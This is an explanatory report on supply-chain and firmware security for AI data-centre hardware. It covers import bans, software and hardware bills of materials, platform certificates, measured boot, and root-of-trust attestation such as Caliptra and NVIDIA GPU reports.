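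Excluding Chinese hardware does not address flaws or tampering in equipment from other countries. AMI, whose BMC firmware contained the MegaRAC flaw, is an American company, and the NSA altered American routers after they left the factory. The personal blog jcmunera.pages.dev notes that the most damaging break-ins by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that targeted telecoms companies, went through American-made Cisco equipment. It argues that banning foreign devices without setting firmware standards for domestic ones gives a false sense of security.

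Inspection covers every supplier, but it is difficult at the scale of an AI data centre. Suppose a cluster has 18,500 modules and 185 of them (1%) contain a hidden chip. Opening 300 modules at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an attacker has altered only ten, the chance falls to about 15%, and the inspector would have to open about 4,800 to get back to 95%. Sampling therefore works well against a manufacturer that alters a whole product line but badly against a spy agency that targets a few machines. These figures also hold only if the inspector recognises an altered module on sight, and a change inside a chip or in its firmware may not be visible.

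It would be cheaper to weigh and X-ray modules, measure their power use and compare their firmware with a known copy than to open them. FlexSFP's extra 0.6 watts would be easy to notice when compared with the power use of an ordinary 10-gigabit module, but harder to notice in a fast module that draws far more. Checking a delivered server against its maker's signed parts list could reveal a substituted module, but not one that the maker had altered.

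Operators can also limit the damage without knowing which module is bad. Encrypting every link protects data from a malicious module of any origin, as does writing switch software that treats the contents of the module's memory as untrusted input. Using modules from different makers on parallel links guards against all of them failing together. Large operators can do all of this now, whereas replacing Chinese production would take years.

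The FCC's exemption process already combines the two approaches to some extent. A company that makes a listed product abroad can apply for a "conditional approval" to keep importing it. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that applicants for the newest categories must disclose their ownership, parts lists, supply chains, software and firmware, and submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States. By late November the government had approved 71 companies, and reviews were taking 24 days on average, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026).

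A promise to build a factory is weak evidence that the firmware is safe, and 24 days is little time to check. The FCC could get more security from the process by having independent laboratories examine each model's firmware and re-examine it whenever the maker changes it. The FDD (2026), a think tank that favours broad bans on foreign components, also wants makers to submit hardware and software parts lists and to notify the FCC of firmware updates.

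A ban that starts with 3.2-terabit modules makes the most sense of the versions under discussion. Few data centres will depend on these modules before 2029, so non-Chinese makers would have time to build capacity. Chinese modules already in use would stay in place, so whatever the FCC decides, encryption and diverse suppliers are worth paying for.

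## Parts lists for servers: bills of materials and platform certificates

An operator can act on a ban or a security warning only if it knows which of its machines contain the part in question. When AMI disclosed the MegaRAC flaw in March 2025, many owners could not tell whether their servers had it. Two kinds of list could have helped them. A bill of materials lists what goes into a product and is the same for every unit. A platform certificate lists the parts of one particular machine, and the maker signs it so that the buyer can check the machine on delivery.

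### What a software bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program or firmware image, the components inside those, and so on. SBOMs are structured files, so an operator's software can search thousands of them at once.

In this invented example, a server maker called Northfield ships BMC firmware built around management software from a supplier called Corvane.

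| Component | Version | Producer | Part of | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield BMC firmware | 2.10 | Northfield | The product itself | 7c1e… |
| Corvane management software | 13.4 | Corvane | Northfield BMC firmware | a930… |
| Web server | 1.4.6 | An open-source project | Corvane management software | Unknown |
| Linux kernel | 5.15 | The Linux project | Northfield BMC firmware | 04bd… |

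If somebody finds a flaw in version 1.4.6 of the web server, the public warning will probably not mention Northfield or Corvane, because few people know that they use it. The owner's software finds the web server in this list and follows the "part of" column up to Northfield's firmware 2.10. The web server's hash is unknown because Corvane delivered its software as one compiled file, so Northfield never had the web server as a separate file.

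Makers mostly write these lists in one of two formats. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is an ISO standard that grew out of efforts to track software licences. CycloneDX came from the security community and is an Ecma International standard. Both can hold everything in the table, and buyers generally have little reason to insist on one.

Inconsistent naming causes more trouble than differences in format. One maker may write "AMI" and another "American Megatrends", and a search for one name will miss the other. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) therefore calls for at least one common identifier per component, such as a Package-URL, which combines a package's type, name and version in a single string. CISA acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the naming problem.

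### The US minimum

CISA published these elements on 29 July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries, replacing a US government list from 2021. There are 17 data fields, ten of them new. Eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. The other nine describe the parts list itself, including who wrote it, when and with which tool, and the author's digital signature. One of these nine records whether the author worked from source code before the build or from the finished file afterwards.

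The 2021 version covered only top-level components, the ones a maker includes directly, while the new one also covers everything those components contain. This matters for flaws like the one in EDK II, because a server maker's boot firmware may include AMI's code, which in turn includes EDK II. A top-level list would stop at AMI's code, so an owner searching it for EDK II would find nothing.

CISA also wants a new list with every release, and wants authors to mark missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld. A buyer can ask for withheld information under a confidentiality agreement, but if the information is unknown, the maker has a problem because it does not know what is in its own firmware.

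None of this is compulsory. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dropped a standard form that government software suppliers used to attest to secure development practices. OMB objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* reports. Under OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), each federal agency decides whether to require an SBOM in its contracts. An agency that requires one for a cloud platform should ask for a list of what is running in production.

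Individual programmes can be stricter. Contractors seeking work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, must prepare component-level lists covering their whole supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

### The G7's additions for AI

An ordinary SBOM has no fields for some parts of an AI system, such as a trained model and the data it learned from. On 12 May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a set of minimum elements for SBOMs of AI systems. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists the seven groups of information they cover: the SBOM itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, properties of the whole system, and performance.

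The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) presents these as additions to the general SBOM elements, because an AI system is also software. A cloud provider that documented its models and datasets in detail would therefore still need ordinary lists for its BMCs, drivers and container software. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it may help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. The French agency ANSSI expects the guidance to change as AI develops.

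### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* lists firmware and integrated circuits among the covered products. Manufacturers outside the EU must comply if they sell there. The Act generally excludes standalone cloud services, so it applies more to the servers in a GPU cloud than to the company renting them out.

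| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the rest, including the SBOM requirement |

Since September, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

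Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a website that ENISA runs. The first version of the site has no interface for automated reporting, so staff must fill in a web form for each event (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The maker must also tell affected users, and the duty covers products already on the market (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*).

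This reporting duty would have helped with only part of the MegaRAC problem. The reporting period starts when a maker learns of an attack. Nobody publicly reported one between AMI's fix in March 2025 and CISA's warning in June, so the duty would not have pushed server makers to release their patches sooner.

The Act's SBOM requirement is narrow. *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a reference page on the Act, quotes the clause, which asks for top-level dependencies "at the very least". A maker must show the list to the authorities on reasoned request but need not publish it, so buyers will still have to ask for it in their contracts. For most products, the maker also assesses its own compliance, according to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, though products in the more sensitive classes face stricter checks.

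The SBOM requirement does not apply to servers sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. Many of the servers that data centres are buying now will therefore never need an SBOM.

### Hardware lists

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a product's physical parts. In September 2023 a task force of US agencies and technology companies published CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management*, a voluntary framework for makers and buyers. Its fields include each part's maker and type, the location of the companies involved, and production details such as lead times and the share bought from each supplier. Lists can nest, so a server maker that buys finished power supplies can place the power supply maker's list under its own.

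The framework gives three purposes for these lists: complying with laws, assessing security and avoiding shortages. Its example of a shortage risk is a pandemic lockdown in Shenzhen. A buyer would search the location field for companies there, then trace them to the products that might arrive late.

The same search would help a manufacturer comply with the FCC's rule on components. A full chip list for a camera or transceiver with a HiSilicon chip would include HiSilicon's name, but the manufacturer would still need to know that HiSilicon belongs to Huawei.

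Under the framework, an HBOM can name the company that supplied a part's firmware, but the task force did not try to cover the code's origin or contents. The list describes the product at the time of sale, and the task force suggested that buyers might get an updated list when the vendor changes the product's version. It also acknowledged that the format needed more work before companies could exchange lists easily.

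The US government has not turned the framework into a general requirement. In its 2026 memo, OMB criticises the previous policy for neglecting insecure hardware and refers agencies to the framework. CISA has moved its announcement of the framework to an archive of material that may be out of date. The FCC asks for parts lists from companies that want an exemption to import foreign robots or inverters, so hardware lists are spreading through individual purchases and licences.

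### Listing the firmware on live machines

A bill of materials describes a product. To use it, an operator also has to know which version each of its machines is running.

Redfish gives BMCs a standard way to report a server's firmware. The BMC keeps a firmware inventory with an entry for each component it recognises, usually including the version number and whether an administrator can update it. An inventory program logs in to each BMC in turn and collects the entries.

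The BMC can read its own firmware version, but has to query the other parts for theirs. Many network cards, drives and GPUs support PLDM (Platform Level Data Model), a protocol from DMTF, the industry group behind Redfish. The BMC sends a request over the server's internal connections, and the part returns its maker, model and current firmware version. It can also report a newer version that is waiting for a restart. This matters on a server like the B200, where many updates take effect only after a reset. An operator who checked only that the update had been delivered might think a card was fixed while it was still running the old code. Parts without PLDM need their maker's own tool, and some will be missing from the inventory.

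The operator then combines the inventory with the SBOMs. Suppose it has 1,000 servers. The Redfish inventory shows Northfield's firmware 2.10 on 400 of them, the newer 2.12 on 100, and another maker's firmware on the rest. The SBOMs show that 2.10 contains Corvane's flawed version 13.4, that 2.12 contains the repaired 13.5, and that the other maker doesn't use Corvane. The operator needs to isolate 400 servers. It needed the SBOMs to learn which firmware contains the flawed version, and the inventory to count the servers running that firmware.

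If the maker supplies no SBOM, the operator or a security firm can analyse the firmware image. A tool unpacks the image into its bootloader, kernel and file system, then looks for traces of known software, such as file names, version text, hashes of known files or distinctive stretches of code. CISA accepts lists made this way and also recommends the technique for finding components that a maker's list leaves out.

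Analysis doesn't always work. Some makers encrypt their images, so a tool cannot unpack them. Others combine several projects into one program and strip out the version text. A maker may also repair an old component without changing its version number, so the tool reports a flaw that has already been fixed. For servers already in data centres, though, analysis will often be the only way to get a list.

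### How a platform certificate works

A server may pass through several warehouses and resellers between the factory and the buyer, and someone can intercept it on the way, as the NSA did with Cisco equipment. A platform certificate lets the buyer check whether the parts are still the ones that left the factory.

1. After assembling the server, the maker runs software that reads the identity of its parts, typically the manufacturer, model and serial number of each.
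2. The maker puts this list into a certificate, along with the identity of a security chip in the same server. This is usually the TPM, which holds a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The maker signs the certificate with its own key and either stores it in the server or offers it for download.
4. On delivery, the buyer's software checks the signature. For this it needs the maker's public key from a source other than the server itself.
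5. The software checks that the certificate belongs to this machine, for example by sending a challenge that only the right security chip can sign.
6. It reads the identity of the parts again and compares the result with the signed list.

Suppose the signed list for a server contains motherboard M-101, network card N-307 and drives D-201 and D-202. The buyer's software finds the same motherboard and drives but network card N-588, and reports that the card has changed. Someone may have tampered with the server, or a reseller may have replaced a broken card. The software can't determine which, so the buyer has to ask.

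Step 5 detects a counterfeit server that carries a certificate copied from a genuine one and serial numbers changed to match. The counterfeit lacks the genuine server's private key, so it cannot answer the challenge.

When the owner replaces a part, the standard from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also defines the TPM, lets them issue a "delta" certificate that records only the change. Each delta certificate refers to the maker's original, and together the certificates form a history of the machine.

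### The NIST demonstration

NIST, the US standards agency, tested the idea with nine partners. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory set-up with equipment and software from Dell, HP Inc., HPE, Intel, Seagate, Eclypsium, IBM, the risk-management company Archer and the NSA. The project began with laptops and then added servers.

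It covered three scenarios. In the first, a maker or another trusted party creates the signed list. In the second, an administrator receives a machine through an untrusted channel, such as a shop, and checks it before anyone uses it. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping the machine on an isolated network until it passes. In the third, software keeps checking the machine while it is in service.

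The makers implemented the certificates in different ways.

| Machines | Where the buyer gets the certificate | What compares the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Dell PowerEdge R650 server | From the server's BMC | Dell's own tool, which works offline |
| HPE ProLiant DL360 server | From secure storage in the server | HPE's open-source tool |
| Server with an Intel board; HP and Lenovo laptops | From Intel's download site, using the serial number | Intel's tools |
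| Dell and HP laptops | From a partition on the laptop's drive | The NSA's open-source prototype |

Dell's tool checks the certificate's signature and challenges the BMC before comparing parts, so a forged certificate fails at once. If a part differs, the tool logs what the factory installed and what it found. Intel's tools read the motherboard, processor, memory, power supplies and drives, among other parts.

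Besides reporting a serial number, each Seagate drive used its own private key to sign a reply to a challenge, so the server could verify that the drive came from Seagate. A drive could also sign a report on its firmware.

The comparisons worked in the cases the project describes, but those cases were easy. To simulate a swapped part on the Intel laptops, the researchers gave the software another machine's parts file, and then the wrong platform certificate. Both checks correctly failed. For the NSA's software, they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring system detected the change. Neither test involved replacing a part in a physical machine. HP's laptops detected a removed cover and locked themselves, but that feature doesn't depend on the certificate.

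Diamond and colleagues state that they did not carry out a comprehensive test or a red-team exercise. They also left changes to the operating system out of scope, and the NSA describes its software as a prototype unsuitable for production use. Several partners supplied both the machine and the tool that checked it. The project therefore shows that makers can produce such certificates and buyers can check them, but it does not show how often the checks would catch real tampering.

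### What the comparison would miss

The comparison in step 6 relies on each part to report its own identity. Most parts report a stored name and serial number, and Moore found that the BMC does not check them. These results follow from how the certificates work.

| What happened to the server | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Somebody replaced a network card with an ordinary one | Mismatch |
| Somebody copied a genuine certificate into a counterfeit server | The counterfeit fails the challenge |
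| Somebody fitted a card programmed to report the old card's serial number | Match |
| Somebody soldered on a hidden chip that does not report itself | Match |
| Somebody altered the firmware of a genuine part and kept its version number | Match |
| A supplier altered a part before the server maker signed the list | Match |

Platform certificates are therefore most useful against thieves, careless resellers and counterfeiters who don't imitate the original part's data. A spy agency could probably copy a serial number, but imitating a Seagate drive would be much harder because an attacker would have to extract the drive's private key or obtain another key that Seagate had approved. Checking for altered firmware requires signed reports of what each part is running and trustworthy values to compare them with. In 2022, Diamond and colleagues hoped to add this check once makers supplied signed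 reference files.

The server maker's certificate also covers only the server itself, so it does not list transceivers that an operator buys separately. An operator could record their serial numbers on arrival, but this would reveal only swaps made after that.

### The lists and the MegaRAC flaw

With a complete SBOM for every product, an owner could have searched for MegaRAC on 11 March 2025, the day AMI disclosed the flaw. The search would have found the affected machines whatever their brand, including some of Dell's switches. The owner could then have isolated those controllers without waiting weeks for a patch.

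Version numbers would have complicated the search, since makers number their repaired firmware differently and might add a fix to an older version. Makers can address this with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which states in machine-readable form whether a flaw affects a particular product and whether a fix is available. The SBOM narrows the search to products containing MegaRAC, and the VEX documents show which of those have been repaired. This works only if makers issue the documents promptly, and in March 2025 some had yet to publish any notice.

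The lists would not have revealed the flaw before Eclypsium did. On 10 March 2025, an SBOM for an affected server would have shown an up-to-date copy of MegaRAC with AMI's 2023 fix. A check against the server's platform certificate would have correctly found it genuine, because the flaw was in the firmware AMI had supplied.

After the LiteLLM attack, a company with an SBOM for each of its container images could also have searched for the two malicious versions without inspecting every machine. But the malicious code stole credentials when it first ran, so the search could only have helped the company identify which credentials to replace.

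### Objections to the lists

Parts lists can omit components or include ones that aren't there. Suppose a firmware image contains ten components and a tool lists nine, eight of them correctly. The tool has found 80% of the components, and 89% of its entries are right. The mistaken entry wastes time when a flaw appears in that component. The two missing components are more dangerous, because owners use lists to decide which machines a flaw doesn't affect. CISA wants a recipient to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if its SBOM does not contain the flawed component.

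CISA considers bill-of-materials tools improved enough since 2021 that recipients can now expect accurate data. It gives no error rates, and its minimum elements do not cover checking a list's accuracy or completeness. A signed list can still contain its author's mistakes. Vendors' statements can be wrong, as when Supermicro's January 2025 advisory listed the X13SEM-F as repaired although its update check still had the flaw. Operators can measure a tool's accuracy by building OpenBMC, so that they know its contents, and running the tool on the finished image.

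The parts supply their own identifying information. This is a bigger problem for live inventories than for platform certificates, because a BMC infected with malware like iLOBleed compiles the inventory for the whole server. An operator can compare the BMC's inventory with the host's, and any difference would be worth investigating, but an intruder who controls both can make them match.

An operator with ten server models, eight firmware images per model and three releases a year would receive 240 SBOMs annually, and nobody would read them. The work of producing and reading so many lists is a good argument against those that exist only to satisfy a purchasing rule, which was OMB's complaint. It is a weaker argument against lists that software generates during the build and searches automatically, since each additional list takes little work.

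Platform certificates need more labour. If 5,000 servers have eight drives each and 1% of the drives fail in a year, the operator replaces 400 drives and must update its certificates 400 times. Without these updates, comparing the servers with their certificates would raise 400 false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Dell's method in the NIST project relied on Dell technicians to update a server's certificate after a repair, which would be slow for an operator that changes its own drives every day.

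Attackers could search published SBOMs for products with a flawed component, but they can already download most firmware and analyse it, as Moore did, whereas many owners lack the time or skill to do so. CISA allows makers to limit access to an SBOM as long as authorised customers can get it and load it into their security tools.

The operator's inventory is much more sensitive than the maker's SBOM because it shows which machines are running which versions, and so which ones still lack a fix. The attack on the EDK II flaw required knowing the exact firmware version, which such an inventory contains. Operators should keep the inventory off the machines it describes and limit who can read it.

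## Attestation: how a component proves which firmware it runs

An infected BMC can falsify the version numbers in a parts inventory. Attestation replaces them with signed hashes of the firmware. The hashes are more trustworthy only if code outside the intruder's control hashes the firmware before it runs, and altered firmware cannot sign a false hash.

### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. A small program runs first and loads a larger one, which takes over and loads the next, until the operating system is running. Under Secure Boot, each stage checks the next one's signature and refuses to run it if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, records the hash (the measurement) and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is. Measured boot therefore doesn't block any firmware by itself, but it leaves a record for somebody else to check.

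Most servers keep that record in the TPM, the security chip that platform certificates use to identify a machine. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes the TPM as a dedicated microcontroller for generating keys, storing them and supporting attestation. It has registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register. The TPM then joins the register's old value to the new measurement, hashes the two together and stores the result:

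new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means writing one value after the other. The boot registers reset only when the machine restarts.

In a toy version, every value is a two-digit number. H joins the digits of the old value and the measurement into one number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The server loads its boot firmware (hash 12), a bootloader (hash 8) and an operating system kernel (hash 24). In the right-hand column, somebody has changed the bootloader, which changes its hash to 9.

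| Moment | Genuine bootloader | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 00 | 00 |
| Boot firmware measured | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Bootloader measured | 1208 → 44 | 1209 → 45 |
| Kernel measured | 4424 → 59 | 4524 → 62 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each result is used to calculate the next. The order of measurement also affects the final value. Measuring the kernel before the genuine bootloader would give 91.

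The altered bootloader is already running when it measures the kernel, so it could record a false hash. In the toy example, recording 21 instead of 24 brings the register back to 59. With SHA-256, finding such a value would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, which is infeasible. The bootloader also cannot erase its own measurement, because the boot firmware recorded it before the bootloader started.

The final value alone does not reveal which stage changed, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements. The person checking repeats the calculation from the log. A log of 12, 9 and 24 gives 62, which matches the register, and the checker can see that the 9 is the measurement that changed. If an intruder edits the 9 in the log to an 8, the calculation gives 59, which does not match the 62 in the register.

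To report the value to somebody else, the TPM signs it with a private key that stays in the chip. The caller first sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the TPM includes it in the signed reply. Otherwise, an intruder could record a good reply and send it again later.

The host's TPM mostly covers what the host's processor loads. The BMC, the GPUs and the network cards each start firmware of their own, so they need their own means of measuring it.

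### Keys that change with the firmware

Many of these chips rely on DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group that needs little more than a secret number in the chip and some read-only code. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe how the code combines the secret with measurements of the firmware:

1. When the chip starts, its read-only code reads the secret, which is unique to that chip, and hashes the first piece of firmware.
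2. It mixes the secret with the hash to make a new secret, and derives a pair of keys from it.
3. It signs a certificate for the new public key that lists the measurement.
4. It puts the old secret out of reach and starts the firmware, which receives only the new one.

The firmware then does the same for the next stage.

Suppose that mixing means multiplying and keeping the remainder after division by 101, and that the chip's secret is 42. Firmware with the hash 8 receives 33, and altered firmware with the hash 9 receives 75. The altered firmware cannot derive the genuine version's key, because it has neither 33 nor 42. It can sign reports with its own key, but the certificate for that key lists the altered hash. (A real chip uses an HMAC, which is impractical to reverse, whereas anyone could work back from 75 to 42 in the toy.)

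A legitimate firmware update also changes the chip's keys, so the verifier should check the certificate chain back to the manufacturer each time instead of relying on the last key it saw.

### Who asks for the report and who checks it

Inside a server, one component requests another's measurements using the DMTF standard SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). According to NVIDIA, the requests usually come from the BMC or from a separate root-of-trust chip on the motherboard. The requester fetches the device's certificates, checks that they lead back to a maker the operator trusts, sends a nonce and receives signed measurements. An ordinary version number in a firmware inventory is not signed.

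If the BMC both collects the reports and checks them, an intruder in the BMC can claim that everything passed. Sending the signed reports to a machine elsewhere to be checked is safer, because the BMC can then withhold a report but not forge one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has a common vocabulary for attestation, called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* applies it to the company's network products. The roles might look like this for a tenant renting a GPU.

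| Role | Task | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed measurements | The GPU |
| Endorser | Certifies that the device and its key are genuine | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements of approved firmware | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Compares the report with the reference values | NVIDIA's online service, or a program the tenant runs |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The tenant, before sending its model weights |

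### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Chip makers have traditionally designed their own roots of trust and kept the designs secret, so a cloud provider had to assess each one separately. In 2022 Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft Azure blog). It is a block of circuitry, with its own firmware, that a chip maker builds into a processor, GPU or drive controller. The founders launched it through the Open Compute Project, where companies share data-centre hardware designs, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now hosts the source code.

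Anyone can use the design for free. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) states that the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three of them can pass a decision. The full block has 1,640,145 logic gates. Kelly's *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025) attributes 521,368 of these, almost a third, to a circuit for cryptography that should withstand future quantum computers.

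The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification explains why the security block belongs inside the processor. A reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip by tapping the wires between it and the firmware memory, but reaching a circuit inside the processor is much harder.

Caliptra is among the first things to run when the chip gets power. Its read-only code checks the signatures on Caliptra's own firmware, measures it and builds a chain of keys, each of which certifies the next:

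- **The factory key** comes from a secret burned into the chip. The maker certifies it during manufacture, and it never changes.
- **The owner's key** also depends on random numbers that the owner can program into the chip on delivery.
- **The first firmware key** also depends on the hash of the first piece of Caliptra's firmware, on whether debugging is enabled, and on which owner's signing key the chip accepts.
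- **The main firmware key** also depends on the hash of the rest of Caliptra's firmware.

A chip can run genuine firmware while its debugging port lets an operator read a tenant's data, so the certificate records an open port. Caliptra clears its secrets before opening the port.

Caliptra records measurements of the chip's other firmware. Each stage hashes the next and sends Caliptra the hash before starting that stage, as in a server with a TPM. Caliptra can hold eight of these measurements before its own main firmware is running. If the chip sends more than eight by then, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next full restart, because any report would be incomplete. Caliptra signs the measurements on request and can also sign SPDM replies for the rest of the chip.

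In this arrangement, called passive mode, Caliptra records whatever measurements the rest of the chip sends. The specification lists a chip that sends false measurements as a threat but leaves the countermeasure blank. Since version 2.0, makers can choose a subsystem mode in which Caliptra also approves the chip's other firmware before it runs. A BMC or similar component typically delivers this firmware, so a compromised BMC could withhold an update, but Caliptra should reject an altered one.

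Caliptra 1.0 appeared in February 2024 with identity and measurement, and version 2.0 followed in April 2025 with quantum-resistant signatures. In October 2025 CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware design for version 2.1, which adds quantum-resistant key exchange and a scheme for managing the keys of encrypted drives. Version 2.1 was still the newest in May 2026, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*.

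### Which products contain Caliptra

Bryankel writes of "broad adoption" but names no product. In the market research note *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, Menting (2025) found that no vendor had announced a product line with Caliptra as of December 2025. Menting considered the chip makers Marvell and Nuvoton implied adopters and expected more in 2026.

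The evidence is firmer for two management chips. ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* (2025) reports that ASPEED's next BMC chip includes Caliptra. ServeTheHome saw the chip on a module from the manufacturer Pegatron in mid-2025, earlier than expected, and assumed that most AST2700s would go into the following generation of servers. Open-source startup code for the AST2700, published by the emulator project QEMU, loads firmware from a Caliptra manifest, which supports the report. Axiado, a smaller competitor, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server-control chips.

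ASPEED's adoption of Caliptra could matter more than its adoption in a single GPU model, because ASPEED's chips run the BMCs of many server brands. Hardware bridges in its AST2400 and AST2500 chips let a host rewrite the BMC's memory. Caliptra would not close such a bridge, but a verifier could detect the altered firmware at the next restart if the server maker uses the feature and somebody collects the reports.

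MacDonald and colleagues, several of whom worked on these projects at Google, treat Caliptra as already in production use. Menting notes that NVIDIA, though a founder of Caliptra, has a proprietary root of trust for each family of GPUs and DPUs.

### How an NVIDIA GPU proves its firmware

NVIDIA built GPU attestation for confidential computing, which encrypts a tenant's data even while a program is using it and is meant to keep out the provider's software, including the hypervisor. Before sending anything valuable, a tenant needs proof that this protection is on. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the attestation exchange.

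1. The tenant's software generates a nonce and asks the GPU's driver for a report.
2. The driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns signed measurements over SPDM.
3. The software fetches the GPU's certificate and checks that it leads back to NVIDIA and that nobody has revoked it.
4. It uses the certificate to check the report's signature.
5. It compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware.

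NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and publishes them in signed files. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes comparing the GPU's measurements with these values using either a verifier on the tenant's machine or a remote service that returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the result contains, including the driver and VBIOS versions and whether the nonce and the measurements each matched.

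NVIDIA's reports use the same open protocol as Caliptra's, so customers can write their own verifiers. The main difference is that anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, while buyers have to rely on NVIDIA and any reviewers it hires to vouch for the root of trust in its GPUs. NVIDIA also certifies the chips, publishes the expected values and runs the remote verifier. Running the verifier locally removes only the last of these dependencies.

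An open design such as Caliptra's cannot by itself assure a buyer that a chip was not altered during manufacturing. Caliptra's specification does not cover the manufacturing steps, and a report signed inside a chip cannot show that the chip's circuits match the published design.

Checking the GPU leaves the processor beside it unchecked. Intel describes a set-up in which its own service verifies the confidential virtual machine on the processor and NVIDIA's service separately verifies the GPU. The tenant needs both results and must know that they came from the same server.

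### Microsoft's root of trust for its own servers

A cloud provider that designs its own servers can build in checks that its suppliers don't offer. Microsoft worked with Nuvoton on a BMC called Hydra. When it announced the chip, Microsoft explained that attackers can use a BMC's privileged connections to the processor to bypass ordinary defences. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes a root of trust inside Hydra that restricts access to the BMC's firmware, checks its signature and measures it. A separate controller, Azure Boost, lets a server join Azure only if its security configuration is approved.

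Measuring BMC firmware in this way would have revealed the single-bit change that Eclypsium made on a rented SoftLayer server. But Microsoft designs the hardware, sets the approved values and does the check itself. Its customers benefit from the check but may not be able to repeat it, whereas NVIDIA's GPU attestation reports go to the tenant.

Microsoft also records approved firmware in a ledger designed so that entries cannot be changed later. This helps if someone steals a supplier's signing key. If verifiers accept only firmware listed in the ledger, the thief has to add the malicious version to it, where the supplier may notice it.

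### Genuine firmware can have flaws

Attestation compares firmware with an approved version, so an approved version with a security hole passes. On 10 March 2025, an accurate attestation report from a server running MegaRAC would have shown exactly the firmware AMI had supplied, which contained the login bypass.

Caliptra itself has had such a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) records that Caliptra's firmware misread the result of one of its checks. During an update without a restart, an attacker with high privileges could exploit this error to bypass verification of another controller's firmware. The affected releases, which include 2.0.0 and 2.1.0, were genuine and correctly signed, so their measurements matched the published ones.

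This was one of many security-relevant bugs in Caliptra. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed the 295 changes to its code between the release of firmware 2.1.0 and late October 2026, and found 34 that fixed such bugs already present in that release. Five of the bugs had CVE numbers. The count includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access.

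Their paper mainly describes a tool that uses language models to look for bugs in roots of trust. Maintainers of Caliptra and two other open projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown. The number of separate bugs is lower, because 37 of the findings come from repeated scans of the same Caliptra code and the researchers did not merge duplicates. Of the 34 known bugs, the tool found 17 with the stronger of two models and 10 with the weaker, so it has probably missed unknown bugs too.

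A verifier can refuse firmware with a known flaw. The certificates for Caliptra's two firmware keys contain a security version number, which the project is supposed to raise when it fixes something critical, so a verifier can require a minimum. In May 2026 the project's list still showed 0 for every release, so the number could not yet be used to tell flawed releases from fixed ones. An operator can compare exact hashes instead, but then has to know which hashes belong to flawed versions. SBOMs and VEX documents should provide this kind of information.

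Bugs in a root of trust's read-only code are worse because that code is built into the chip, so removing them means replacing the chip.

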